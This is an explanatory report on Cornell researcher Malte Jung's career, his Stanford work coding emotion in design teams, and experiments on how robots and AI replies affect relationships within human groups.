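# Malte Jung: career and research on robots and AI in human groups

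## Training, posts and the Cornell lab

Malte F. Jung is an associate professor of information science at Cornell University who studies how robots and artificial intelligence (AI) change the way people treat one another, for instance whether two coworkers who share a robot end up thinking better or worse of each other. He focuses mostly on these effects, while much other research on new machines examines whether people can use them or like them. Jung trained as a mechanical engineer in Munich and at Stanford, wrote his first papers about human designers, and turned to robots in the early 2010s. At Cornell he founded the Robots in Groups Lab, and he now directs the Interplay Research Studio.

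### Robots, groups and affect

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the field that studies how people and robots act towards each other, and its main conference is also called HRI. Manufacturers adopted robots in the 1970s and 1980s, and a couple of early studies found that the robots reduced workers' fatigue but also left them idle for longer and gave them less time face to face with coworkers. Few researchers followed this up. According to *Robots in Groups and Teams* (2020), a literature review Jung wrote with Sebo, Stoll and others, HRI researchers spent decades mainly studying one robot with one person, and only later studied teams, families and classrooms.

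Sebo and colleagues define a group as "two or more individuals who are connected by and within social relationships". They count a pair as a group, which some scholars dispute. A team is a group whose members share a goal, depend on one another for their tasks and interact socially. The review covers how robots affect groups and teams of people, so the robot need not belong to either. Group dynamics are how a group's members treat, judge and influence one another over time. These dynamics are more than the sum of the individual members. Sebo and colleagues cite research in which a group's collective intelligence depended on its social processes and not on how intelligent its members were.

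People also behave differently towards a robot when they have company. In one study, university students in groups were three times as likely as students on their own to let a robot into and out of a locked dormitory. But pairs who played a game against a robot competed harder and cooperated less than single players did, and groups of three were greedier. Sebo and colleagues attribute this to intergroup bias, the tendency to favor one's own group, with the robot as the outsider. Children who listened to two robots' stories in groups of three remembered less than children who listened alone, probably because they were also attending to each other. Software trained on single children to recognize disengagement did significantly worse on children in groups, so the outward signs of disengagement seem to be different in a group.

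Much of this evidence comes from short encounters. Sebo and colleagues collected 103 papers, covering 101 separate studies, up to April 2019. The median experiment had 12 groups per condition, and 79% of the experiments lasted a single session. One session can show how a group first reacts to a robot, but it provides little evidence of how members will treat one another after months of working with it.

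The other concept that runs through Jung's career is affect, meaning emotion that shows in face, voice, words and posture. Limiting the definition to what shows is practical, because nobody can see what an engineer feels in a meeting, but two trained observers can watch the same video, note each sneer or laugh, and check whether they agree.

### Munich and Stanford

Jung earned a diploma in mechanical engineering, at the time the usual German engineering degree, at the Technical University of Munich. He then completed a PhD in mechanical engineering with a minor in psychology at Stanford University's Center for Design Research. Stern Strategy Group, which books his talks, lists a "dual Ph.D." in the two subjects at the top of its profile of him but a minor in psychology further down. The biography for his 2025 talk *Machine-Mediated Teamwork* also lists the minor, so this report uses that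 version.

Jung first studied designers. The earliest entries in a computer-science bibliography, *Malte F. Jung*, are a 2004 paper on what designers need from teaching tools and a 2006 paper on how design teams think through dialogue. By August 2011 he was also studying emotion, and he presented a paper with Larry Leifer, a Stanford engineering professor, at a design conference in Denmark. In that paper, *A Method to Study Affective Dynamics and Performance in Engineering Design Teams*, Jung and Leifer wrote that researchers had studied for years how designers interact and how well they perform, but had done little to explore the role of emotions in the link between the two. In May 2012 Jung, Jan Chong and Leifer followed it with a study of affect and performance among programmers who work in pairs.

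After his doctorate, Jung stayed at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Work, Technology and Organization. His first two papers on robots date from 2013. One examines whether a robot makes complex teamwork easier by backchanneling, which means giving small signals, such as nods, that show a listener is following. The other describes a way of crowdsourcing human-robot interaction (HRI), using contributions from many people to work out how a robot should behave, and includes a trial in a public place.

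Pamela Hinds and Cynthia Breazeal, who both co-authored the backchanneling paper, were important in this turn. Hinds, a Stanford professor who studies technology in teams, had been writing about robots at work since at least 2004, when she published an experiment on people who share a task with a robot. Sebo and colleagues cite that paper when they describe how HRI moved from pairs to groups. Breazeal, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds social robots, which communicate with people through speech, gesture and expression.

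Moving from human teams to robots was probably a smaller step for Jung than it looks, because he already had a way of recording how team members treat each other. An experimenter can have a robot respond in exactly the same way to dozens of teams, which is hard to arrange with a human colleague, and then compare the teams that got the response with those that did not. In March 2015 Jung, Nikolas Martelaro and Hinds published an experiment of this kind, in which a robot intervened in a team's conflict.

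Jung listed Stanford as his affiliation on the May 2012 paper and Cornell on the March 2015 paper, so he joined Cornell between those dates.

### Posts and honors at Cornell

Jung was first an assistant professor of information science, according to an older profile, Human Nature Lab's *Malte Jung*. By August 2025 he was an associate professor. *Cornell study examines MLBs AI strike zone system* (2026), a local news report based on an article by Louis DiPietro in the *Cornell Chronicle*, lists him at the same rank in March 2026. He also has appointments in the graduate fields of computer science, communication, mechanical engineering and cognitive science. A graduate field at Cornell is a group of faculty, often from several departments, who supervise graduate students in one subject, so Jung can supervise students well outside information science.

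He is the Nancy H. '62 and Philip M. '62 Young Sesquicentennial Faculty Fellow, a title he already had as an assistant professor. The US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. He has also won best paper awards at the conferences HRI, CHI (human-computer interaction), CSCW (how people work together through computers) and UbiComp (computing built into everyday objects). His biography does not list the titles of the winning papers.

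Much of the work Jung has published at the UbiComp conference is not about robots. It includes a 2015 paper on technologies that subtly influence behavior and a 2016 paper on EmotionCheck, a wearable device that aims to calm its wearer with false heart rate feedback. Elsewhere he has co-written papers on language-learning games and on electric car drivers who worry about running out of charge. Many, but not all, of these projects deal with emotion, as does his work on teams. The robot experiments are only part of his bibliography, which has at least 96 papers from 2004 to 2024.

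### The Robots in Groups Lab

As an assistant professor, Jung led the Robots in Groups Lab. According to the Human Nature Lab's profile, it aimed to add to the basic understanding of group dynamics and to learn how robots shape those dynamics "implicitly and by design". A robot built to calm a quarrel shapes a group by design. Implicit effects are unplanned, as when a machine hands out work unevenly and the person given less comes to resent the person given more. Jung wanted to understand emotion in teams that work with robots, and to build robots that would act on a team's emotions to help it work.

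He pursued the subject with other HRI researchers, partly through workshops. One on human-robot teaming took place at the HRI conference in 2015. Two more followed in 2017, *Robots in Groups and Teams* at CSCW and *Robots in Group Context: Rethinking Design, Development and Deployment* at CHI. CSCW and CHI are not robotics conferences, so these workshops brought the subject to people who study teams and software and might never have worked with a robot. Other researchers, including Fraune and Wullenkord, ran a workshop on the same subject, *Groups in Human-Robot Interaction*, at RO-MAN, another conference on robots and people.

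For the 2020 review, Sarah Sebo and Brett Stoll searched the leading HRI conferences and journals, then looked up the publications of everyone who had taken part in the CSCW workshop.

The review also includes an argument for CSCW researchers, who had long sorted technologies by whether people use them at the same time and in the same place. That scheme works for email or a shared document, which serve a team as tools or infrastructure. Sebo and colleagues think it works badly for a robot, which is physically in the room and which people perceive as an agent of its own. They cite studies in which people complied more with a robot, or learned more from it, than they did with an agent that had no physical body. This is a reason to study robots separately from other technology at work, but less clearly a reason to treat them as teammates, a question on which Jung later took a firm position.

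### The Interplay Research Studio

By February 2025 Jung's group was using the name Interplay Research Studio, which, unlike its earlier name, doesn't mention groups or robots. A machine-written review of its website from that month, Computational Philosophy's *interplay-research-studio*, quotes its mission as the study of a "playful back and forth between people and things".

The studio's stated purpose covers a wider range of technologies and settings than that of the earlier lab, which studied how robots shape group dynamics. In August 2025, Jung described the studio as exploring the interplay between people and automation, and how AI systems transform the environments, relationships and values they enter into. That description includes text-message assistants as well as robot arms, and settings such as hotels and sports. The studio has kept the lab's interest in emotion and relationships.

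Jung's working method also changed, or at least what he emphasizes about it. He wants the studio to bring the practice and sensibility of an art studio to information science and robotics, and to develop new ways of studying interaction "in the wild", meaning in the places where people encounter the machines. At an event in April 2026, he argued that robotics needs art studio practice, field observation and interaction design as well as engineering, according to *Designing Robots in the Wild* (2026) by the design firm IDEO.

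Judging by the publications, the work that the new name describes was under way before the name changed. Papers on AI support for text messages and on a surgical robot in the operating room appeared in 2018, as did an article by Jung and Hinds that called for more robust theories of robots in the wild. Papers on research through design, an approach in which making an object is a way of finding something out, appeared from 2021, and one on a robotic toaster followed in 2023. Several of these projects would not have qualified for the 2020 review by Sebo and colleagues, which required a physical robot that was autonomous or seemed so, with at least two people present. The review excluded surgical robots as tools under a person's control. The camera system that judges pitches in baseball, one of the studio's recent subjects, would not have qualified either, because it has no robot body.

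The experiments continued, and Jung's 2025 talk drew on some in which robots allocated resources or AI generated messages. He used them to argue that researchers and designers should stop thinking of the machine as a humanlike "teammate" and look at its place among human relationships. The review took a more cautious position, without assuming that a robot is a member of the group. Stern Strategy Group's profile, modified in February 2026, still advertises an account of what happens when "machines become teammates". That phrase is the agency's, and it fits poorly with Jung's own argument.

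### Collaborators and students

Jung's main collaborators from his Stanford years are Leifer, on design teams, and Hinds, on robots. Brian Scassellati, a roboticist at Yale, and Sebo were co-authors of the 2020 review. Sebo finished her doctorate at Yale that year with work on robots that promote inclusion, trust and cohesion in a team, and is now an assistant professor at the University of Chicago. Selma Šabanović of Indiana University, one of the organizers of the RO-MAN workshop, has also worked with Jung. Hannah Pelikan, Amy Cheatle and Steven Jackson co-wrote the study of the surgical robot with him.

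Jung's recent collaborators at Cornell include Karen Levy, who studies law and technology, and David Mimno. Both worked with him on the baseball project, which Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Baseball*. The paper's first author, Andrea Wen-Yi Wang, is also at Cornell.

Waki Kamino, the second author, is a doctoral student in information science. She works on companion robots as well as baseball, and Ikigai Tribe's *Waki Kamino on Companion Robots* presents her research on how such robots might give older adults a sense of purpose and connection. Brett Stoll was at Cornell when he and Sebo did the search for the review.

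Houston Claure, a former doctoral student, worked with Jung on how a robot should divide resources among the people it helps. By May 2024 he had moved to Yale's computer science department and was still working on the same problem. In *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, Claure (2024) counts both the tools a robot hands out and the direction of its gaze as resources.

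## Coding emotion in design teams at Stanford

Before he worked with robots, Jung wanted to know whether a few minutes of a design team's emotional behavior could show how well the team would perform months later. According to the Hasso Plattner Institute's profile of him as a doctoral student, he had had a few bad experiences on teams and wondered why designers in some teams get along so well and even seem to design better.

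### A method from marriage research

Most research on emotion and performance relied on questionnaires, which are cheap, but Jung and Leifer were concerned that people's own theories about what makes a team succeed could bias their answers. A designer who thinks good teams are cheerful may remember a successful project as more cheerful than it was. Another researcher had analyzed what designers said, but a transcript leaves out tone of voice and facial expression.

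Jung found an alternative in the work of John Gottman, a psychologist who studies married couples. Gottman and his colleagues filmed couples discussing a disagreement, and trained observers classified the affect that each spouse showed. Jung and Leifer highlight a study in which Gottman and Robert Levenson predicted the fate of marriages with 93% accuracy from 15 minutes of video. The predictions depended in particular on whether a couple showed more positive or more negative affect. In another study, the first three minutes of a conflict discussion were enough to predict divorce with 80% accuracy.

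Gottman also had an explanation for why the balance might matter, which Sonalkar, Jung and Mabogunje applied to engineers in *Emotion in Engineering Design Teams*. As long as positive affect outweighs negative, people attribute a colleague's sharp remark to the situation, such as a bad day. Once the ratio of positive to negative falls below one, they attribute it to the colleague's character, and the relationship gets steadily worse.

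Conflict researchers at the time generally held that disagreement about a task helps a team and that personal animosity hurts it. Sonalkar and colleagues suggested that the first can turn into the second. For example, two engineers could argue about a chair with interest or with contempt, and repeated contempt could make the conflict personal. The chapter contains no test of this idea.

### From a conversation to a score

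The first step is to bring a real team, one that also exists outside the study, into a laboratory. Jung and Leifer expected people to behave somewhat differently there but assumed that a team with a hostile style would still look more hostile than a friendly team.

The researchers then set up a conflict, because a polite meeting may not show much difference between teams. They adapted a procedure psychologists had developed to provoke strong emotions in pairs. The team first talks about its project requirements, to get used to the room. Two short tasks produce a topic the members disagree on, which they discuss for 15 minutes on camera. Afterwards they fill in questionnaires about their feelings.

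Those 15 minutes are a thin slice, a short sample of behavior that researchers use to predict a later outcome. The idea comes from the psychologists Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal, who showed people silent 30-second clips of teachers and found that the viewers' judgments matched the teachers' end-of-semester evaluations. The two also combined 38 studies and found that slices of 20 seconds to five minutes revealed a good deal about long-term characteristics.

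Next, trained observers code the slice. In the well-known Facial Action Coding System, observers record the movements of individual facial muscles. Jung used two schemes from marriage research in which observers judge what the behavior means from face, voice, words and posture together. With the Rapid Couples Interaction Scoring System (RCISS), observers choose codes for the speaker and the listener at each turn. In Jung's version, a speaker might show interest, criticize or give a "yes-but", and a listener might nod along, look away or stonewall (refuse to respond at all). The Specific Affect Coding System (SPAFF) has codes for specific kinds of affect, such as contempt, and also works for larger groups.

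Sonalkar and colleagues give an example of what such coding adds. Three engineers discuss what they should have finished for a final presentation. One of them, Tom, suggests starting from the ideal result and taking things away, and Becky answers "Ok". From their words alone, they seem to agree, but on the video Tom's voice drags as he makes the suggestion, Becky looks contemptuous as she accepts it, and Tom rolls his eyes a few moments later.

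The researchers then check whether the observers agree, but raw agreement can mislead. Suppose that two coders each mark 80% of turns as neutral and 20% as emotional, entirely at random. They will still agree on 68% of turns. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agree on 84% of turns, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, so they have achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. Jung and Leifer explain this check in their 2011 paper but give no kappa values for their own coders.

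Even reliable codes may not apply in other cultures. Sonalkar and colleagues recorded and coded their teams in a European-American setting, and they note that engineers and observers in East Asia or Africa might read the same behavior differently.

The last step is to compare the affect scores with a measure of performance that the researchers collect later.

### Programmers, negotiators and students

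Jung and Leifer tried the method, or parts of it, on three sets of teams. The first set was 17 teams of professional programmers, recorded in an earlier laboratory study as they built a tool for scheduling meetings. Jung coded a five-minute slice that began five minutes into the main task, to skip the initial chatter. RCISS did not work in its original form, because programmers at work are much less emotional than quarrelling couples. Many of the differences between the teams were in how people listened, so Jung and Leifer changed the codes to capture this.

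The second set was 26 pairs of students from a negotiation class, who argued over the cost of a car repair. The researchers again coded five minutes of video with the modified RCISS. Emotions ran higher than among the programmers, but most of the differences between pairs still came from the listener's small signals of attention. This may help explain Jung's later interest in a robot that backchannels, or gives such signals.

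Only the third set used the whole method, including the staged conflict. It covered 35 students in nine teams on a nine-month graduate course in mechanical engineering at Stanford. RCISS did not work for teams of more than two, so the researchers switched to SPAFF, which others had already used with cancer support groups. The conflict task worked better than they expected. They saw almost every emotion on the list, including short moments of sadness in several teams.

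Coding a 15-minute session took six to eight hours per team member, so 35 students required between 210 and 280 hours, not counting any second coding to check agreement. Coders also needed two to three weeks of training. Other researchers had predicted the results of negotiations from automatic measurements of how people talked in the first five minutes, which would take far less time. Jung and Leifer replied that such measurements are hard to turn into advice, whereas a team that learns it showed contempt knows what to change. Contempt is a clearer thing to act on, but the advice is useful only if less contempt would improve the team's work.

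### The results of 2012 and 2016

The 2011 paper describes the method but reports no performance results. Jung, Chong and Leifer reported the first in their 2012 paper on pair programming. They calculated what they then called group hedonic balance, the balance of positive to negative affect that a pair expressed in a five-minute slice. According to the abstract in *Affective Presence* (2012), the CHI program page for the paper's session, this balance accounted for up to 35% of the variance in performance, and the result held for both objective and subjective measures.

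Explaining 35% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, which is large for research on teams. The estimate is also imprecise. If the analysis used all 17 teams from the earlier recordings, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 70% of the variance. "Up to" also means that 35% was the highest result among several measures of performance.

In his 2016 journal paper *Coupling Interactions and Performance*, Jung identified two predictors of design team performance in 15 minutes of conflict. One was group affective balance, a new name for the same kind of measure. The other was hostile affect, a set of specific negative behaviors that marriage researchers also associate with failing relationships. He used these to distinguish high-performing from low-performing teams up to six months in advance, with up to 91% accuracy.

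The strength of this result depends on the number of teams. If each team counts once, the 91% cannot come from the nine student teams of the 2011 paper, because eight correct out of nine is 89%. The smallest possible number is 11 teams, with ten classified correctly. Coin flips would get at least ten of 11 right less than 1% of the time, so even a result from 11 teams would probably not be luck, provided that Jung had fixed the rule for sorting teams beforehand. But with only 11 teams, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 59%, and one more mistake would have lowered the measured accuracy to 82%.

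### The dispute over Gottman's predictions

Criticism of Gottman also mainly concerns whether the researcher fixes the rule beforehand. In 2001 the psychologists Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep warned against predicting divorce without cross-validation, which means working out a formula on one group of couples and testing it on another. Researchers who already know which couples divorced can find a formula that fits those couples very well, but partly because it fits their accidental features, so it will usually do worse on new couples.

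Gottman and Levenson were sometimes open about this. In *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), they called their model post hoc and put the word "predict" in quotation marks. Popular accounts were less careful. According to an article in Scientific American, readers could predict with 93% accuracy whether a couple would still be married in 14 years, just by noticing how often four behaviors occurred in one conversation.

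The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* offers a defense. It accepts that the first of Gottman's seven studies of divorce was post hoc, but describes the other six as true prediction, because Gottman began each with a hypothesis about what leads to divorce and then followed the couples. It also lists replications by other groups, such as Rand Conger's at Iowa State University. (The institute traces its own figure of 93.6% to a 1992 study, and not to the later paper that Jung and Leifer cite.)

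This reply only partly answers the objection, because a researcher can choose the factors in advance and still work out their weights afterwards. The institute also states that each later study added variables, so the studies did not all test the same formula.

Accuracy figures also need to be compared with the simplest possible guess. In one of the institute's examples, 130 couples stayed married and 17 divorced, and the institute calculates that nobody could reach 90% accuracy by picking blindly. But guessing that every couple would stay married would be right 88% of the time. The 14-year sample in Gottman and Levenson's 2002 paper is a harder test, because 21 of the 79 couples divorced and the same guess would be right only 73% of the time.

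Other marriage researchers take a middle position, which seems right. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* acknowledges that few individual studies have been crossvalidated, but argues that enough of them agree to support the main patterns. Hostile conflict is therefore probably a risk factor for divorce, but the 93% figure is a poor guide to how accurately anyone could predict divorce among couples outside the original study. The same caution applies to Jung's 91%, and more strongly if the sample was small, because a rule with two measures and a cutoff can easily fit a dozen teams by chance.

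### Replication and cause

No other group appears to have repeated Jung's test on new design teams with performance as the outcome. The closest work comes from the Technical University of Munich, where Jung took his first degree. Ettner's *Till Exit Do Us Part* describes a study in which the founders of more than 100 two-founder startups discussed an ongoing disagreement on camera while researchers measured their stress. The more contempt founders showed, the less satisfied they were with their cofounder and the more they wanted to leave three months later. Founders with the highest stress during the conflict were the most likely to say after six months that they intended to leave.

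Ettner's study supports extending findings about marriages to work teams, and its sample is much larger than Jung's sample of student teams. But wanting to leave a company is closer to wanting a divorce than to designing a good product, and Ettner reports no link with business performance. Later results may show one, since the Gottman Initiative at TUM, the project behind the study, has enrolled over 400 cofounders and surveys them every four months about topics including funding and whether the firm survives.

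Two other lines of research support weaker versions of Jung's claim. In *Thin Slices of Workgroups*, Satterstrom, Polzer and colleagues had observers judge the effectiveness of groups from video clips of 10 to 60 seconds, which tests judgments based on short clips but not Jung's codes. DeChurch and colleagues (2013) combined 45 studies covering 3,218 teams and found that how teams handle their differences explained a further 13% of the variance in performance, beyond what the amount and topic of conflict explained. This agrees with Jung's emphasis on how people argue, but it does not show that 15 minutes are enough to sort good teams from bad ones.

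None of these studies establishes whether affect changes performance. Two or three months into a project, a team's members may be hostile because they already know their design is failing. Skilled programmers may enjoy a task more from the first minutes and also do it better. In either case, affect would predict performance, but a coach who made the team friendlier would not improve its work. Testing for a causal effect requires an experiment, and Jung used a robot in his.

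## Experiments with robots and AI in groups

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide how a machine behaves, randomly assign people to different versions of that behavior, and measure how the people treat each other. Random assignment spreads friendly and hostile teams about evenly across the versions, so if teams with one kind of robot talk more, the robot is the likely cause.

A robot can change how people in a group treat each other without improving their work. In a 2020 review, Sebo and colleagues distinguish these effects using a framework adapted from research on human groups in the 1960s and 1970s. In this framework, a robot's behavior affects how people interact, and the interaction then affects outcomes such as speed, errors and satisfaction. By 2019 there was good evidence that robots affect interaction. For example, some had led older adults in care facilities to talk more.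 Jung had worked on a robot that helped young children resolve conflicts over toys, and on Micbot, a swiveling microphone that evened out participation in three-person discussions. *Social Mediation through Robots*, a 2024 review Jung co-wrote with Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, uses an extended model of this kind for robots intended to improve a group's interactions.

### Robots meant to help a group

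In *Engaging Robots* (2013), Jung, Lee and colleagues had 73 people each search a mock collapsed building with three robots and a confederate (someone secretly working for the researchers). When the two humanoid robots turned and nodded as people spoke, people felt less stress on the complex version of the task and reacted faster to a blinking button, a sign of lower mental load. But people also rated the nodding robots as less competent, and their teams did not find significantly more items.

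Jung's next experiment used a staged attack on a team to test whether a robot could perform repair, an attempt to undo the harm of a hostile or hurtful act during a conversation. While the study was under way, he explained in Stanford Magazine's *Will They Eat Our Lunch?* (2014) that quick repair after a negative comment is one sign of a team that works well, as it is of a good marriage.

In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015) gave 57 teams (114 participants) a problem to solve. During the task, a confederate attacked either the task or a person, and a robot then either tried to repair the harm or did not intervene. Each of the four conditions had about 14 teams. The researchers measured the teams' affect, their performance, and how members saw the conflict and each other's contributions.

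Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the robot's repair after a personal attack made the groups more aware of the conflict, which groups otherwise tended to suppress. Jung and colleagues suggest that the repair drew attention to the broken norm.

It is less clear whether drawing attention to conflict helps a team. A team that ignores an insult may carry the resentment into its next meeting, and a robot that points out the insult gives members a chance to deal with it. But the robot could also turn a passing remark into a quarrel. Jung and colleagues conclude that robots can aid a team by regulating conflict, but greater awareness of conflict is only a first step towards that. To find out whether repair helps, researchers would have to follow teams for longer and use an attacker whom the others have to keep working with.

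They staged the attack because, according to Stanford Magazine, robots at the time lacked the sensors and AI to perceive and respond to emotions. Today's language models can often recognize a hostile remark in a transcript, so a researcher could now have a robot try to repair quarrels that teams start themselves.

A robot may also affect a group without intervening in a conflict. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (2020), Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues had 153 people play a railroad-building game on tablets in 51 groups, each with three people and one small humanoid robot. If one player failed to complete a track, the whole group lost the round. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice in 30 rounds.

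After each round, the robot in the "vulnerable" condition admitted a mistake, told a personal story or made a joke. It might apologize for losing the round and add that robots make mistakes too, or recall its soccer team's undefeated season. In the neutral condition it gave facts, such as the percentage of rounds the group had won. In the silent condition it said nothing at the end of a round.

People spoke roughly twice as much with the vulnerable robot, averaging 254 seconds each over the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between people. In total, participants spoke to their human teammates for 178 minutes in the vulnerable-robot condition and 83 minutes in each of the other two.

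Traeger and colleagues also measured how evenly the three people shared the talking. For a group of three, their measure works out as:

inequality = 1.5 × |person's share of the group's talk − 1/3|

A person who does a third of the talking scores 0, and a person who does all of it scores 1. The average was 0.25 with the silent robot, the score of someone who does half or a sixth of the talking. It was 0.14 with both the vulnerable and the neutral robot. So a robot that spoke seems to have evened out the conversation, and its vulnerability made no further difference. In later comments, people with the vulnerable robot described their groups as more fun and positive, but not more supportive.

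The experiment is good evidence that what a robot says can change how much people talk to each other. It cannot show which part of the robot's script did this, because the same condition included admissions, stories and jokes. A robot that only joked might have worked as well. The study also provides little evidence about performance, since the researchers had built some of the failures into the game. And 73% of the participants barely knew their teammates, so they had an awkwardness to get over that colleagues of several years mostly don't.

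*The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes an experiment with teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot. When the robot verbally supported the outsider, the outsider spoke more but received fewer spoken backchannels from the insiders. The robot may have replaced some of the encouragement that people would have given each other.

### Machines that divide things among people

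Many robots at work have no social purpose and just hand things out. Jung and his students use the term "machine allocation behavior" for a machine's decisions about how to divide resources, tasks or turns among people. Examples are a robotic arm that passes a tool to one of two mechanics and software that picks which employee gets a raise.

Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, tested this with a plain robot arm. The robot had a head and eyes in 83% of the studies that Sebo and colleagues reviewed, so using an arm helps check whether the effects depend on a humanlike body. Jung's team asked 62 pairs of people to build the tallest tower they could from 20 wooden blocks. The arm handed over one block at a time, and only the person who received it could place it. In half of the conditions each person got ten blocks, and in the rest one person got 13 and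 the other seven.

The study used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. The experimenter told participants that the robot arm had learned from hundreds of earlier teams and would give each block to whoever could best help at that moment. To make this believable, the experimenter had participants recite "Mary had a little lamb", supposedly to calibrate a microphone that actually did nothing.

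Pairs whose blocks were divided unequally were less satisfied with their relationship, scoring 5.65 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.16 for pairs with an equal split. The difference is fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations, though both groups were clearly satisfied. Tower height did not differ significantly. In one video, a woman holds out her hand for the next block, but the arm gives it to her partner. She tenses and pulls her hand back, and he looks uncomfortable. A few seconds later they smile at each other, which Jung and colleagues interpret as an attempt to repair the moment.

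Some of the dissatisfaction may have been about money rather than blocks, because the experimenter paid the pairs before they filled in the survey. Each pair split $8 equally when the blocks were equal, but when they were unequal one person got $6 and the other $2, a wider gap than the 13-to-7 split of blocks. The cover story probably mattered too, because someone who believes that the arm picks the more helpful person will take seven blocks as a judgment on their skill. A worker who knows that a machine serves the nearest person may not mind getting less.

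Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, studied the same question online, without a robot. They paired 232 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to play Tetris. Only one player controlled each falling block, and an allocator chose which player. In some pairs each player got half of the blocks, and in others one player, picked at random, got 90%. The researchers told some pairs that the allocator was a person and others that it was an AI, but it was always the same kind of simple algorithm.

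| | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 90% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to partner (1–7) | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to allocator (1–7) | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Fairness of the division (1–5) | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Fairness of the process (1–5) | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Pair's average score | 896 | 548 | 896 |

Players with few turns felt more distant from their partner, although the partner had no say in the division. They also rated the division and the process as less fair. Players with 90% of the turns gave about the same ratings as players with half. Believing that an AI rather than a human was allocating the turns made no significant difference to players' ratings of fairness or closeness.

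The last row shows a conflict between raising the score and keeping the players on good terms. The unequal division gained 348 points on average, or 64%, but it lowered the pair's average closeness from 3.57 to 3.10 and its average rating of the division's fairness from 3.66 to about 3.3. A machine built to maximize the score would choose the unequal division, while one built to keep the players on good terms would choose equal turns. Someone must decide how many points a unit of closeness is worth before a formula can settle the choice. The answer also depends on the setting. Two strangers who play once lose little by feeling distant, but distance between two nurses on the same ward could eventually harm the work as well.

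Unequal turns did better even though the algorithm picked the favored player at random, not for skill. Claure and colleagues suggest that players who alternate may get in the way of each other's strategies, for instance when one clears single lines while the other stacks blocks to clear several at once. If so, the result may apply more to tasks where one person has to follow a plan through than to tasks that people can easily split. There was no such gain in the tower experiment, where the inequality was milder.

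The evidence for the gain is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 alongside a coefficient of 193.9 with a standard error of 174.8, but an estimate that uncertain could easily be due to chance. That coefficient covers only the pairs who believed an AI was allocating turns. For all pairs, the averages and standard deviations put the gap of 348 points roughly three standard errors from zero if the two kinds of pair were similar in number, so the gap is probably real. But some of it may come from longer games, because players could continue after the required five minutes.

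Another result, about dominance, is too unclear to use. According to the abstract, players who got more turns saw their partner as less dominant when an AI allocated the turns than when a human did, but the introduction and results section report the opposite.

Claure and colleagues also argue that fairness develops over time. Two players may end a game with equal turns, but if one had nearly all of the early turns, the other will probably have felt cheated for most of the game. Most studies of fair algorithms evaluate single decisions, such as one loan or one hire, and would not detect this. The researchers recommend that a machine explain an unequal division or find other ways to include the person who gets less, but they did not test either remedy in their experiment.

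Later work partly supports the finding on unequal treatment. Dolan (2025), in *New study shows that a robot’s feedback can shape human relationships*, reports on two experiments by Ting-Han Lin, Sebo and others, in which pairs of strangers discussed personal questions while a robot agreed or disagreed with each of them. In one, with 150 people and a lamp-like robot that could only nod or shake its head, pairs felt closer when the robot treated both members the same. They felt closest when it disagreed with both, perhaps because this gave them a common enemy. In the other, with 172 people and a talking humanoid robot, equal treatment mattered much less than tone, and pairs felt closer when the robot was positive.

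The lamp result is consistent with the tower experiment, which also used a machine without a face or a voice. The contrast between the lamp and the humanoid is harder to interpret, because the humanoid was tested with museum visitors in the United States and the lamp with university students in Israel. The robot's feedback did not significantly change how pairs reached their joint answers in either experiment, so the effect was again on their relationship rather than their work.

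### AI-suggested replies

Machines can also mediate conversations by supplying people's words. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied smart replies, short suggested answers that a user can tap to send. By 2017, these made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail.

In their first experiment, 219 pairs of Mechanical Turk workers used a chat program to agree on how the site should handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided for each person whether they would see suggestions from Google's system. Nobody knew whether their partner had them. People who had the suggestions sent 10% more messages per minute, and smart replies made up about 14% of all messages.

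A simple comparison of people who use many smart replies with people who use few would be misleading, because the heavy users may be friendlier or lazier to begin with. Hohenstein and colleagues therefore used a method from economics called instrumental variables. In its simplest form:

effect of use = (change in ratings when the partner has suggestions) / (change in the partner's use of them)

The researchers randomly assigned who had suggestions, so personality cannot explain the top line. The method assumes that having suggestions affects the ratings only through their use. This would be false if, for example, people saw a cheerful suggestion and then typed a cheerful message of their own, although the researchers found no significant change in the tone of what people typed when they themselves had suggestions.

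By this estimate, people rated a partner who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt more affiliation with them. They also wrote more positive messages back, even not counting any smart replies they sent.

By contrast, the more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they found them, and the less affiliation they felt. These suspicions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), which accounted for about 5% of their variation. Someone who had not used AI could therefore still be viewed less favorably because their partner suspected it.

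But the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so this part of the result is a correlation. People who already found their partner cold or evasive may have concluded that a machine was writing the answers. The evidence that using AI helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that being suspected of using it hurt, although the second finding is better known.

A second experiment, with 291 pairs, tested whether the tone of the suggestions carries over into the conversation. Each pair saw either Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones, or none. Negative suggestions led to more negative conversations than positive ones or Google's did. When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences almost disappeared, so the suggestions changed the tone mainly because people sent them. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly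 more positive than no suggestions did, which weakens the general claim that smart replies make people's language more positive.

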